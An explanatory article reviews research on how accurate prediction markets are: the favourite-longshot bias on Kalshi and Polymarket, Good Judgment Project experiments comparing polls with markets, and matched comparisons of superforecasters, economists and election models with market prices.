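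Bürgi and colleagues still found the bias on Kalshi in the last days of trading, so something else must sustain it there. They built a model in which traders disagree about an event's probability and choose whether to post an offer or accept someone else's. Disagreement alone did not reproduce the returns in the data. The model fitted well once the average belief was also shifted about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so that traders on average gave a 10% event a 13.6% chance. A fairly small misjudgement is therefore enough to produce heavy losses on cheap contracts, although the good fit does not show that this is the actual cause.

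Traders also seem to like betting that things will happen. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) analyzes 41.6 million Kalshi trades and finds that people buy too much Yes in markets that mostly end in No. The money they lose helps cover what market makers, who post offers on both sides, lose to better-informed traders. In *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, Jonathan Becker calls a similar pattern an "optimism tax" and reports that Kalshi buyers of Yes at 1 cent lost 41% of their stake on average. A correction that treats Yes and No alike misses this pattern, which is one reason the intercept in Le's formula matters.

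### When the bias reverses within two days

In Polymarket's daily temperature markets, a correction can quickly go out of date. Each market divides a city's possible maximum temperatures into ranges, usually 7 to 11, and sells a contract on each. Exactly one contract pays out. In *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) studied 2,189 of these markets in ten cities between December 2025 and July 2026, tracking prices from 48 hours to one hour before the day's temperature peak.

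Between 30 and 48 hours before the peak, contracts at 10 cents or less were slightly overpriced, by about 0.9 points at 48 hours. This fits the longshot half of the usual favourite-longshot pattern, in which longshots are overpriced and favourites are underpriced. By three to nine hours before the peak, these contracts had become slightly underpriced. Contracts between 75 and 95 cents became overpriced in the last 12 hours, by about 10 points at six hours. A trader who bought them because favourites are usually underpriced would have overpaid.

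The result agrees with Le's figures from Kalshi, where slopes for weather contracts are also below 1 in the last two days. Three to six hours before closing, the slope is 0.73, so an 85-cent price corresponds to a probability of 78%. Both studies suggest that traders read too much into the latest weather information, although neither tests that explanation.

Qiu and Qiu then tested whether correcting for the bias improves forecasts. They fitted a flexible correction curve to markets up to the end of May, used June to check their choices, and tested the curve on 310 markets in July. The average log loss fell from 1.4450 to 1.4445. Neither this change nor the changes in two other scores, including the Brier score, could be distinguished from zero. Most prices were already close to calibrated, and the curve could do little to correct the few that were not.

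Targeting the overpriced favourites worked better on paper. Qiu and Qiu bought $10 of No whenever Yes cost between 75 and 95 cents in the last 12 hours. Only 21% of the 184 trades in July won, but the winners paid enough to produce a total profit of $933 after fees, or 51% of the stakes (95% confidence interval 2% to 103%). A similar rule, buying No when Yes cost 10 cents or less, won 98% of 11,924 trades but lost 0.2% of the stakes.

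These calculations use average trading prices and ignore the gap between bid and ask. The No contracts in the profitable test cost roughly 13 cents each, so paying two cents more for each would cut the return before fees from 55% to about 35%. That would still be an excellent return for a few hours, but the result comes from a single month. A trader would also need enough sellers at those prices on the day.

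### What is left after costs?

Whether traders can profit from the usual bias depends a good deal on the type of order. A maker posts an offer and waits, while a taker accepts an existing offer. Kalshi charged fees only to takers during the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers above 50 cents made small gains. The average loss across all contracts was 20% before fees.

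That average gives every contract equal weight, however little it cost, so it can be negative even though one trader's loss is another's gain before fees. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyer loses 40% on average. The person on the other side pays 95 cents, wins 97% of the time and earns 2% on average. The average of the two returns is −19%. Becker finds much smaller figures in 72.1 million Kalshi trades, with takers losing 1.12% and makers gaining 1.12%. In Becker's data, 5-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time, so buyers lost less than a cent per contract but 16% of their stake.

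A trader can profit from the bias only if the pricing error exceeds the cost of trading. The regression line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to all their Yes contracts implies that 70-cent contracts were underpriced by about 0.6 cents on average, and 90-cent contracts by 1.3 cents. The taker's fee is 1.47 cents at 70 cents, more than twice the error. At 90 cents the fee is 0.63 cents, which leaves about 0.7 cents to cover the gap between bid and ask.

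That gap is often larger. Bürgi and colleagues give the example of a Kalshi contract on US inflation six days before the figures came out in May 2025. Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72, so buying both cost $1.04 for a guaranteed return of $1. A taker on either side paid two cents more than the midpoint. Takers on Kalshi lost an average of 31% per contract after fees, compared with 10% for makers, and also did worse than makers on expensive contracts.

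Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, which they could collect within days and reinvest. But the standard deviation of the return on each contract was 33%, so a trader would need about 640 independent contracts before the expected gain was twice its standard error. Posting an offer also doesn't guarantee a trade, and a trader who wants to buy a lot may have to offer a worse price. In the inflation market, someone accepting the best offer on Yes could spend only $33.60 before the price went up.

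Kalshi has since started charging makers too. According to a fee table from River Markets, they pay 0.37 cents on a 70-cent contract, about 0.5% of the stake, which would leave most of the 2.6%. But the bias may be fading. The regression coefficient that measures it fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first months of 2025. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that traders may not have known about the pattern before. They leave open whether it will now disappear, as patterns in other financial markets have tended to after publication, or is inherent in markets where traders judge probabilities differently.

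On Polymarket, the size of the favorite–longshot bias depends on the method of averaging. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analysed 588 million trades up to March 2026 and calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held it until the market resolved. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. The loss is 6% when every contract counts equally, and it becomes a 4% gain when each group of related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, counts once. Cheap contracts did worst in the groups with many contracts and in those that attracted the most money.

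Favourites give steadier results. Contracts bought at 90 cents or more earned 0.83% before fees. The bias also appears in busy markets, since the contracts with the most earlier trading had both the largest losses on longshots and the largest gains on favourites. But takers, who accept existing offers, did not reliably share in those gains. Per dollar spent, they earned 0.88% on favourites, slightly more than makers. With every contract counted equally, takers lost 0.46% while makers gained 0.64%. A taker who bought favourites across as many markets as possible would therefore have lost money even before fees.

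Returns on favourites also differ by subject. In sports, favourites had no consistent advantage, as expected from Le's slopes. In politics, purchases at 90 cents or more earned 1.4% per dollar, though that figure covers all stages of a contract's life, not only the last weeks. Polymarket's current taker fee for elections is 0.45 cents on a 90-cent contract, or 0.5% of the stake, so about 0.9% would remain if the pattern continued. At that rate, one losing contract wipes out the expected profit on more than 100 others of the same size. Political contracts are also especially likely to lose together, because a single election can settle dozens of them in one night.

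## Do forecasting crowds beat markets in controlled experiments?

A forecaster can correct the usual errors in market prices without knowing anything about the events. Forecasting communities make a stronger claim, that their members judge events better than traders do. This is hard to test from their track records, because communities and exchanges attract different people and ask different questions. The Good Judgment Project avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to trade or to state probabilities.

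The project ran these experiments for a tournament held by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Most questions were geopolitical, such as whether Viktor Yanukovich would leave office as president of Ukraine before 10 May 2014. The project scored forecasts with the 0 to 2 version of the Brier score.

### Traders and poll forecasters

The experiment in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* covered 261 events over two seasons. The project randomly assigned people to a prediction market, a prediction poll where they worked alone, or a poll where they shared information in teams. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. After each season the project moved its superforecasters into a separate group, so this experiment compared ordinary volunteers with each other. They were hardly typical of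 the public, since everyone needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests before starting.

The traders used play money. Their market had an order book, as Kalshi and Polymarket do, but was much smaller. In both seasons its prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. Team polls became more accurate than the market prices when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, puts the reduction in error at 10% to 20%.

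The polls' advantage therefore depended on the statistical method used to combine forecasts. A market also gives good forecasters more influence, but only after they have built up earnings. Atanasov found that the algorithm could start giving better forecasters more weight after about 20 questions. People who revised their forecasts often and in small steps also tended to be more accurate, and the algorithm took that into account too.

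People who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who didn't. This is a problem for markets, where traders are supposed to bet more when they know more than others. Atanasov later found that traders often misjudged when to bet heavily.

In the most important result for short-horizon questions, Atanasov and colleagues report that team polls beat the market when the answer was months away, but that the two were about equally accurate in the last few weeks. The overall scores don't show this because the project scored a forecast for every day that a question was open. The median question was open for 82 days, so only about 37% of its scored days fell in the last month. Polls could therefore lead by 10% to 20% overall with almost no lead near the end.

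Tied-up money may explain some of the market's early weakness. The poll's lead over the price also has to shrink once both are close to the right answer, because the difference between their squared errors becomes small.

### Asking traders what they believe

Poll forecasters and traders also work with different information, since traders can watch the price. Dana and colleagues removed this difference by getting both kinds of forecast from the same people. The project had randomly assigned 535 people to trade in a play-money market, and they had to estimate the probability of the event before placing each order. They could see the last price and the six best offers on each side during both steps.

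Nobody paid the traders for stating accurate probabilities, but they seem to have taken the task seriously. Only 16% of orders would lose money on average if the trader's own stated probability were right. Traders whose stated beliefs were more accurate also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.55.

Dana and colleagues then combined the beliefs in stages, using settings chosen on data from an earlier year:

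| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent fifth only | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of price and extremized beliefs | 0.210 |

The first two steps account for most of the improvement. The researchers scored each person from 0.1 to 1 for past accuracy and raised the score to the fourth power, so a forecaster with the top score counted 10,000 times as much as one with the lowest. Both steps copy what a market already does, since the price comes from the latest trade and successful traders have more money to bet. Comparing a simple average of forecasts with market prices is therefore a poor test of whether stated beliefs are less informative than trades.

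Extremizing lowered the score by another 0.007. The final lead over the market was 0.017, or 7.5%, although the paper's text gives the percentage as 12%. Dana and colleagues calculate that this lead is equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%.

The beliefs beat the price by a margin that could be luck, but the average of the beliefs and the price beat it by a statistically significant margin. The average scored better than the price on 85% of the questions. It is half as far from the price as the beliefs are, so the difference between its score and the price's score varies much less from question to question.

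The scores also show how far apart the two forecasts were. On the 0 to 2 scale, the midpoint's score is the average of the two scores minus half the squared gap between the forecasts. The average of 0.227 and 0.210 is 0.2185, which is 0.0085 above the midpoint's score. The squared gap must therefore average 0.017, so prices and beliefs typically differed by about 13 percentage points. That is a large disagreement given that both came from the same people, and it explains why combining them helped.

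### Prices did better near the end

Dana and colleagues also scored the two halves of each question's life separately:

| Period | Price | Beliefs | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.271 | 0.232 | 0.240 |
| Second half | 0.185 | 0.191 | 0.181 |

The beliefs' whole advantage came from the first half. In the second half, prices were slightly more accurate than beliefs, and averaging the two improved on the price by only 0.004.

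In that second half, the beliefs still discriminated slightly better than prices, 0.341 against 0.334. Their calibration was worse, with an error of 0.031 against 0.019, because they had become too extreme. The researchers used the same extremizing formula throughout, and it may have been too strong once people had more information and were already confident. If both forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, the beliefs would have scored 0.160 and the prices 0.166. Nobody could have made that correction exactly in advance, but the result suggests that a poll needs less extremizing as the deadline approaches.

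The second half of a question open for 102 days still covers more than seven weeks. To look closer to the end, Dana and colleagues fitted a linear model relating the score difference to the time left and the bid-ask spread. With a spread of zero, prices beat beliefs by an estimated 0.042 just before the question resolved. That lead shrank by 0.014 for each additional month left, so beliefs did better when more than about three months remained.

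A wide gap between bid and ask favours the beliefs. If the gap is 10 percentage points, the price's lead falls by another 0.02, and beliefs beat prices until about seven weeks before the question resolves. At around 21 points, the two are level even at the end. These crossing points are rough because they come from a straight line fitted to all the data. But the pattern suggests that a busy market is hard to beat on a question that resolves within weeks, and that thinly traded contracts offer a somewhat better chance.

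Dana and colleagues later corrected a chart of prices against beliefs, but none of these scores changed. The original chart included both answers to each yes-or-no question, so half of its points mirrored the other half (*Corrigendum*). In the corrected chart, prices are mostly higher than beliefs. Extremizing may explain part of this gap, since it lowers probabilities that start below 50%.

Early prices were also too high. In the first half of questions, events priced between 41% and 50% happened only about a quarter of the time. Many questions asked whether something would happen before a deadline. Buyers of Yes collected at once if it did, and otherwise had until the deadline to sell or take the loss. That makes Yes more attractive than its probability alone justifies. Forecasters looking at similar contracts on a public exchange should check whether Yes is overpriced there too.

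### Better forecasters or a better system?

The first two experiments used ordinary volunteers. In the tournament's last season, Atanasov and colleagues compared ordinary volunteers with superforecasters and had both groups use both systems. Among the superforecasters, 122 traded in one market and 139 took part in a team poll. The ordinary crowds were more than three times as large, with 404 traders and 430 poll forecasters.

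These markets did not use an order book. Traders bought from and sold to a program that always quoted a price, under a system called the logarithmic market scoring rule. If people have bought *y* shares of Yes and *n* shares of No, the price of Yes, as a share of the payout, is

e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

The constant *b* determines how much each trade moves the price. The project set *b* to 250, so buying 100 shares of Yes in a new market moved the price from 50% to almost 60%.

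The season before, the project had randomly assigned about 1,300 people to either an automated market or one with an order book. Over 147 questions, the automated market was more accurate, scoring 0.211 against the order book's 0.245 (p = 0.024). The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders, where someone who wanted to trade might find nobody on the other side. So part of the polls' lead in the first experiment probably came from the order book having too few traders.

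The four crowds in the last season answered the same 136 questions:

| System | Ordinary crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Accuracy depended more on who took part than on whether they traded in a market or stated probabilities in a poll. Using elite forecasters reduced the Brier score by about 0.045, or 21%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Polls beat markets by an average of 0.015, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

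Using elite forecasters also mattered more than using the statistical algorithm. The simple average of the elite poll scored 0.166, while the ordinary poll scored 0.203 with the full algorithm (lower is better). The researchers also drew ten random pairs of elite teams, each with 24 to 28 people, and the simple average of every pair beat the ordinary poll's best result.

The elite crowds did not win by being better calibrated. To separate calibration from discrimination, the researchers used a version of the Brier score without partial credit for near misses on questions with ordered answers, so the totals are slightly higher:

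| Crowd | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite poll | 0.009 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary poll | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Elite market | 0.021 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary market | 0.011 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The two polls had almost the same calibration error, and the elite market had the largest of all four crowds. The elite crowds did better because they were much more able to tell which events would happen. Their calibration charts alone would have given no reason to choose the elite poll over the ordinary one.

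### Making the elite market less cautious

Part of the elite market's calibration error was easy to correct. The poll algorithm extremized its forecasts, but the market's prices were not extremized. Atanasov and colleagues extremized the elite market's prices with an exponent of 1.32, the value that had worked best in the previous season. This exponent turns 70% into 75%, and it lowered the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161. The best exponent in hindsight, 1.75, would have turned 70% into 81% and lowered the score to 0.158, almost the same as the elite poll's 0.156.

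The milder correction is close to the one that Le's more careful checks support for political prices on Kalshi in the last month. But Dana and colleagues found that extremizing did not improve the prices in their order-book market. In an automated market, prices can also be underconfident because *b* is too high, which means traders have to buy a lot of shares to move the price as far as they think it should go.

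The elite comparison, unlike the earlier experiments, did not assign forecasters to the poll or the market at random. Of the 107 superforecasters who had worked in the elite poll the season before, 85 chose to stay and 22 moved to the market. New superforecasters mostly continued with the system in which they had qualified. Atanasov and colleagues think the lack of random assignment may have helped the elite poll slightly.

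The project also invited superforecasters to workshops and put those in the poll into teams with other strong forecasters. On average, they answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each. The elite crowds' lead therefore reflects effort and strong teammates as well as talent, though rankings did persist to some extent from one season to the next.

In these data, the closest comparison to superforecasters against a public exchange is the elite poll against the ordinary market. The poll's score was 27% lower (better). This agrees with a claim quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that superforecaster teams beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%. The same poll beat elite traders by only 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. All these scores are averages over each question's whole life, so it is unclear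 how much of the 27% lead would remain in the last month.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

Penn Today repeats a much bolder claim, that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information. David Ignatius reported a version of it in the Washington Post in November 2013, citing a participant in the project. The usual evidence is a later, unpublished comparison by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and three colleagues.

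Goldstein's team compared an internal market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, with the Good Judgment Project's most accurate way of combining its poll forecasts, rather than comparing superforecasters with analysts. On 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's method was 34.7% more accurate. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of the company Good Judgment explain that this method combined forecasts from ordinary participants and superforecasters. There was no separate result for superforecasters. Fewer than 20% of the questions had been settled when Ignatius's article appeared, so his figure may have come from another source.

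The comparison also confounded who was forecasting with how their forecasts were combined. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb, gives the scores as 0.23 for the analysts' market and 0.15 for the project's best method. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its poll forecasts did notably worse. The project gained its large lead only after an algorithm weighted and extremized the poll forecasts.

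Nobody knows how analysts would have scored if the same algorithm had combined their probabilities, but the reviewers suspect it would have closed much of the gap. Goldstein's team also picked the project's best method after seeing the results. They reported that several other methods were within 2% of it, so a lucky choice of method is a minor concern compared with the difference between a poll and a market.

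The analysts' market may also have been a weak opponent. In a related study, people read intelligence reports, estimated the probabilities that the reports implied, and gave their own forecasts. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (Mandel, 2019) found that these individual forecasts were as accurate as the market's, which suggests that the market gained little from combining its traders' judgments.

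It is still interesting that traders without secret information, unpaid except for gift certificates given to active participants, kept up with analysts who had it. But the analysts may have been trading outside their specialities. One reply to the Arb review gives the hypothetical example of an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the ruble. The evidence supports the conclusion that well-combined forecasts from volunteers beat a small internal market, but it does not show that a superforecaster is 30% more accurate than an analyst.

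### Would the results hold on a public exchange?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the markets were small, used play money and ran on questions that stayed open for months. Traders started with $10,000 in play money and competed for places on a leaderboard. In the season with both kinds of market, a typical question attracted 70 to 80 traders, and questions averaged about 300 orders each. Someone who spotted an obvious mistake in a price could not make a living by correcting it or bring in more money to do so.

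Removing the superforecasters also made the ordinary market weaker than a public exchange would be. Each season it lost some of its most successful traders, whose growing wealth should improve a market's prices. The ordinary polls lost their best forecasters too, but the practical question is whether a poll can beat a public exchange, where the best traders can stay as long as they want.

It is uncertain how much using real money improves the accuracy of prediction markets. Technicalities and colleagues cite three studies that compared real-money markets with play-money ones. All three found similar accuracy in sports, but one found that real-money markets were more accurate on other events. In Scientific American, Atanasov accepts that stronger incentives and thousands of traders might improve markets.

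The project's scoring method raises another problem. Each question's score was an average over the days it was open, and many questions closed early if the event happened. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, it does so on the tenth day and the question closes; otherwise the question stays open for 100 days. The first day's forecast then makes up a tenth of the question's score if the event happens, but only a hundredth if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by saying 53% on the first day.

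As technicalities and colleagues note, this gave the project's poll forecasters a reason to state probabilities that were too high, while its traders had no such incentive. Some of the polls' measured lead could therefore come from the scoring rule, though it is unclear whether many participants noticed the incentive. The scoring rule probably does not explain the result of Dana and colleagues, whose traders received no reward for their stated beliefs and mostly stated probabilities below the price.

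These objections matter most for the polls' lead over ordinary markets. They matter less for the finding that elite crowds beat ordinary ones, which held in both polls and markets. A reader commenting on a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that two of the researchers founded Good Judgment, a company that benefits from that finding. The company has less to gain from the near tie between elite traders and elite poll forecasters.

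Hanson designed the project's automated market and was on another team in the tournament. In the Overcoming Bias post *Elite-Only Financial Markets*, he agrees that a manager with enough participants and questions could get better forecasts by keeping only the most accurate people. He is more worried about public institutions. If market prices guided law or policy, whoever decided which traders counted as elite would come under pressure to favour some groups or protect insiders. He therefore recommends letting as many people as possible trade.

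Hanson applies the same idea to the stock market. Allowing only the best 2% of would-be speculators to trade might make prices more accurate, but skilled speculators make most of their profits from less skilled ones. Without those less skilled traders, the rest would compete for much less money and have less reason to look for pricing mistakes, unless someone subsidised the market. Superforecasters trading with play money did not face this problem.

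A public exchange can keep its weaker traders and still have accurate prices if the better traders bet much more. Another reader of Hanson's post argues that exchanges should remove limits on trading so that the best traders can grow rich enough to set the price. In a busy market where that has happened, a forecasting community would be competing against prices closer in accuracy to those of the elite market, which scored 0.173, than to those of the ordinary one, which scored 0.215.

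## How do forecasters compare with public markets on central banks, company results and elections?

Public exchanges use real money and have open membership, unlike the Good Judgment Project's markets. Nobody can randomly assign people to trade on Polymarket or join a panel of superforecasters, so the evidence comes from matched comparisons, which score a price and a forecast taken on the same day for the same event. Most of these comparisons cover interest rates, economic data, company earnings or US elections, where the results arrive on dates known in advance.

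### Interest-rate decisions

A central bank can raise its interest rate, cut it or leave it unchanged, so forecasts of its meetings are easy to match with prices. Karvetski, in *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, used 25 recent meetings of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. He is a data scientist at Good Judgment, and he compared its superforecasters' combined forecast with Polymarket's prices on every day for which he had both:

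| Brier score averaged over | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| 1,756 days | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| 25 meetings | 0.102 | 0.126 |

The superforecasters also had the better score on 76% of the days. Their score was 0.024 lower than Polymarket's, a difference of 15% when averaged by day and 19% when averaged by meeting. That is in line with the Good Judgment Project's last season, when the elite poll beat the ordinary market by 27% and the elite market by 10%.

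The number of days makes the result look firmer than it is. Suppose the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 80%, the price is 70 cents, and neither changes for two months. If the bank cuts, that one disagreement counts as 60 daily wins. Averaging by meeting removes that problem but leaves only 25 results, some of which depend on the same judgement. A forecaster who correctly expects a bank to hold rates all spring will be right at several meetings in a row. Karvetski gives no margin of error. Good Judgment also sells these forecasts, and it chose a subject on which it already had a good record.

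Timing is the bigger difficulty for short-horizon questions. The comparison covers about 70 days per meeting, so at least 57% of the days fall more than a month before the decision. Karvetski does not score the last month separately.

Kalshi's prices before one Fed meeting suggest that forecasters may have little room to beat the market in the last few weeks before a decision. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) tracked prices for the July 2025 meeting, when the Fed left its rate unchanged. The implied chance of a cut rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors. A strong jobs report, almost four weeks before the decision, then pushed the chance of no change above 90%. If the right outcome is priced at 90 cents and a cut at 10 cents, the market's squared errors across the three outcomes add up to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Even a forecaster who was certain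 of the result could gain only that much, which is less than the superforecasters' average lead. Most of that lead therefore probably came earlier, or from the few meetings that were still in doubt near the end.

Good Judgment's comparison with interest-rate futures, contracts on the Fed's rate that banks and funds trade on the Chicago exchange CME, also favors the superforecasters. Good Judgment published *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) in the week of the December 2025 meeting, when the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 99%. The futures had implied lower odds throughout the run-up but had caught up by then. The company expected to finish the year about twice as accurate as both the futures and Polymarket, though a ratio of two scores can be large even when both are close to zero. Karvetski cites a later company post that reports a third yearly win over the futures.

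According to the same post, Polymarket's prices simply followed the futures. If so, beating Polymarket on interest rates means beating a very large professional market, which is more impressive than beating a small exchange. But a futures price gives an average interest rate, and the usual method of converting it into probabilities assumes only two possible outcomes. Diercks and colleagues show that for September 2025 this method gave a 75% probability of a quarter-point cut, while Kalshi's contracts spread the probability over a wider range. Part of a forecaster's lead over the futures could therefore come from this conversion rather than from knowing more about the Fed.

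By the day before a Fed meeting, forecasters have almost no room to improve on the market price. The outcome that Kalshi's traders considered most likely at that point has been correct at every meeting since 2022. The futures did slightly worse, and the difference is statistically significant, but it comes from a single meeting. In September 2024, traders were split between a quarter-point and a half-point cut, and Kalshi's prices favoured the half-point cut that the Fed made. Karvetski's scoring would treat both as a cut, so even at that meeting a forecaster had little chance to improve on the price the day before.

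### Economic data and company earnings

Kalshi also lists contracts on inflation and unemployment figures, and here the rivals are professional economists. Bloomberg asks them for a forecast shortly before each release and publishes the consensus. To get a comparable number from Kalshi, Diercks and colleagues used contracts with different thresholds. If "inflation above 2.5%" costs 70 cents and "above 2.6%" costs 45 cents, traders are putting a 25% chance on a figure of exactly 2.6%. Repeating this for every pair of thresholds gives a full set of probabilities, with a mean and a median. The average errors on the day of release, in percentage points, were:

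| Figure | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi mean | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.117 | 0.107 |

Kalshi's lead on headline inflation is weak evidence of better judgement. The researchers compared Kalshi with the consensus 18 times, using two measures of error and three ways of summarising Kalshi's prices. Three comparisons, all for headline inflation, were significant at the 10% level. About two would be expected by chance. Kalshi's traders also had more information, because they could see the consensus and any later news before the release.

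*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that the inflation forecasts implied by Kalshi's prices stayed broadly in line with a Reuters poll of economists. Neither source therefore adds much to the other's central forecast.

Unlike the surveys, prices give a probability for each possible figure. Diercks and colleagues checked these probabilities 28 days before each release and again on the day, and found them fairly well calibrated. The main exception was that low inflation and low unemployment happened slightly more often than prices implied. A forecaster looking for pricing errors in the month before a release would start with contracts on high inflation, which seem to have been a little too expensive.

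The market's advantage looks clearer on company earnings. In September 2025, Polymarket began listing contracts on whether a company's earnings per share would beat the analysts' consensus, with the threshold fixed when the contract opened. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, studied the 299 contracts from the first two months. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that the company would beat the threshold, the market was right 68% of the time a week ahead and 77% a day ahead. Gómez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, gives the second figure as 78%. Forecasts that analysts issued while the market was open were on the right side of the threshold 62% of the time.

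But 74% of the companies beat the threshold. Someone who predicted "beat" every time would have done better than the analysts, and better than the market a week ahead. Even on the last day, the market's lead over this rule was only three percentage points, or about nine companies. Analysts have a reason to aim low because company managers like to announce that they have beaten expectations. The share of companies that beat expectations has risen from about 45% in 1983 to roughly 75%. Traders could outperform the analysts just by noticing that they aim low.

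However, hit rates probably understate what the traders knew. A forecaster who knew only the base rate and always forecast 74% would have had a Brier score of 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192 on the 0 to 1 scale. Prices on the last day had a standard deviation of 0.19. If they were calibrated, their discrimination was 0.19², or 0.036, and their Brier score was about 0.192 − 0.036 = 0.156, which is much better.

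The analysts' forecasts still contained information that prediction-market prices had not absorbed, at least in these young and fairly small markets, where traders staked an average of $23,000 per contract. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that surprises relative to the analysts' forecasts explained 3.6% of the variation in share-price movements after company announcements. Surprises relative to the prediction markets' forecasts explained 4.0%, and the two together explained 5.8%.

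### The elections of 2022 and 2024

Election forecasters compare better with markets because they publish probabilities and try to get them right. Scott Alexander's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, on Astral Codex Ten, reproduces a chart of the 2022 midterms in which every forecaster who wasn't betting real money beat every real-money market. It also cites Maxim Lott's longer comparison, which found FiveThirtyEight and the markets about equally accurate over several elections, with FiveThirtyEight slightly ahead once the latest results were in.

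Rossbach (2026), in *When Do Prediction Markets Improve Election Forecasts?*, looked at a fixed set of Senate and governors' races in 2022 and 2024. He averaged market prices with the forecasts of a statistical model based on polls and other political data, and measured how much the model's Brier score changed:

| Time before the election | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 28% lower | 28% lower |
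| 30 days | 5% lower | 14% lower |
| 1 day | Higher | Little change |

On the last day of 2022, the midpoint between the model's forecast and the market price scored worse than the model alone. Since a midpoint scores better than the average of the two forecasts' scores, the price must have scored even worse than the midpoint, which agrees with Alexander's chart. The same reasoning suggests that the model and the price scored about the same the day before the 2024 election.

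In 2024 the markets did much better, particularly on the presidency. Crane and Strumpf compared Kalshi's prices with the leading poll-based models over the last month:

| Contests | Money staked on Kalshi | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| President, 56 states and districts | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
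| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| 24 House districts (last six days) | $0.24 million | 0.241 | 0.192 | – |

Kalshi's lead over FiveThirtyEight shrinks as less money is staked, and FiveThirtyEight is ahead in the small sample of House districts. Crane and Strumpf add that Sethi and colleagues also found that some models beat the market in less visible races.

The state results add little evidence to the national one, because polls underestimated Trump in much of the country at once and he won all seven battleground states. The trading losses that Crane and Strumpf calculated for followers of the models have the same weakness. Someone who bet on The Economist's forecasts against Kalshi's price every day for a month would have lost the entire stake on the national race, but every bet was on Kamala Harris, so the losses all came from the same mistake. Senate races depend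 somewhat more on local conditions. Before fees, the same method would have earned 5% on those races with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and lost 7% with The Economist's.

Kalshi supplied the trading data for the paper and has a stake in the result. This is less of a concern for the accuracy scores because the prices and the rival forecasts were public at the time.

### Does a correct call vindicate the price?

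Alexander argues that Trump's victory told people almost nothing about who had the better forecast. Just before the election, the real-money markets put Trump's chance at about 60%, while Metaculus and other forecasters put it at 50%. Alexander had been 90% confident that Metaculus was closer to the truth. After Trump won, Bayes' theorem gives

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 88%

His confidence should therefore drop by only two points. Someone who began with no preference should now favour the markets' estimate by about 55 to 45. If the true chance were 60% every time, it would take roughly 150 independent elections for the evidence to favour 60% over 50% by 20 to 1.

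Alexander also thinks one trader widened the gap between the market and the forecasters. Until early October, Polymarket's price for Trump was usually about four points above Metaculus's forecast. Then a French trader known as Théo began to bet tens of millions of dollars on Trump, and the gap grew to as much as 13 points. Prices on other exchanges also rose as traders exploited the differences between them. Alexander estimates that without Théo the price would have been about 54%. He sees no reason why the true probability should depend on how much money one man had to bet.

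This argument is persuasive about how little one election can prove. It is less convincing as a reason to prefer 50%, since Théo had commissioned private polls and might have been right. It also means that the good scores of Polymarket, Kalshi and the betting exchange Betfair in 2024 were not separate successes. Crane and Strumpf accept that these prices depended on each other.

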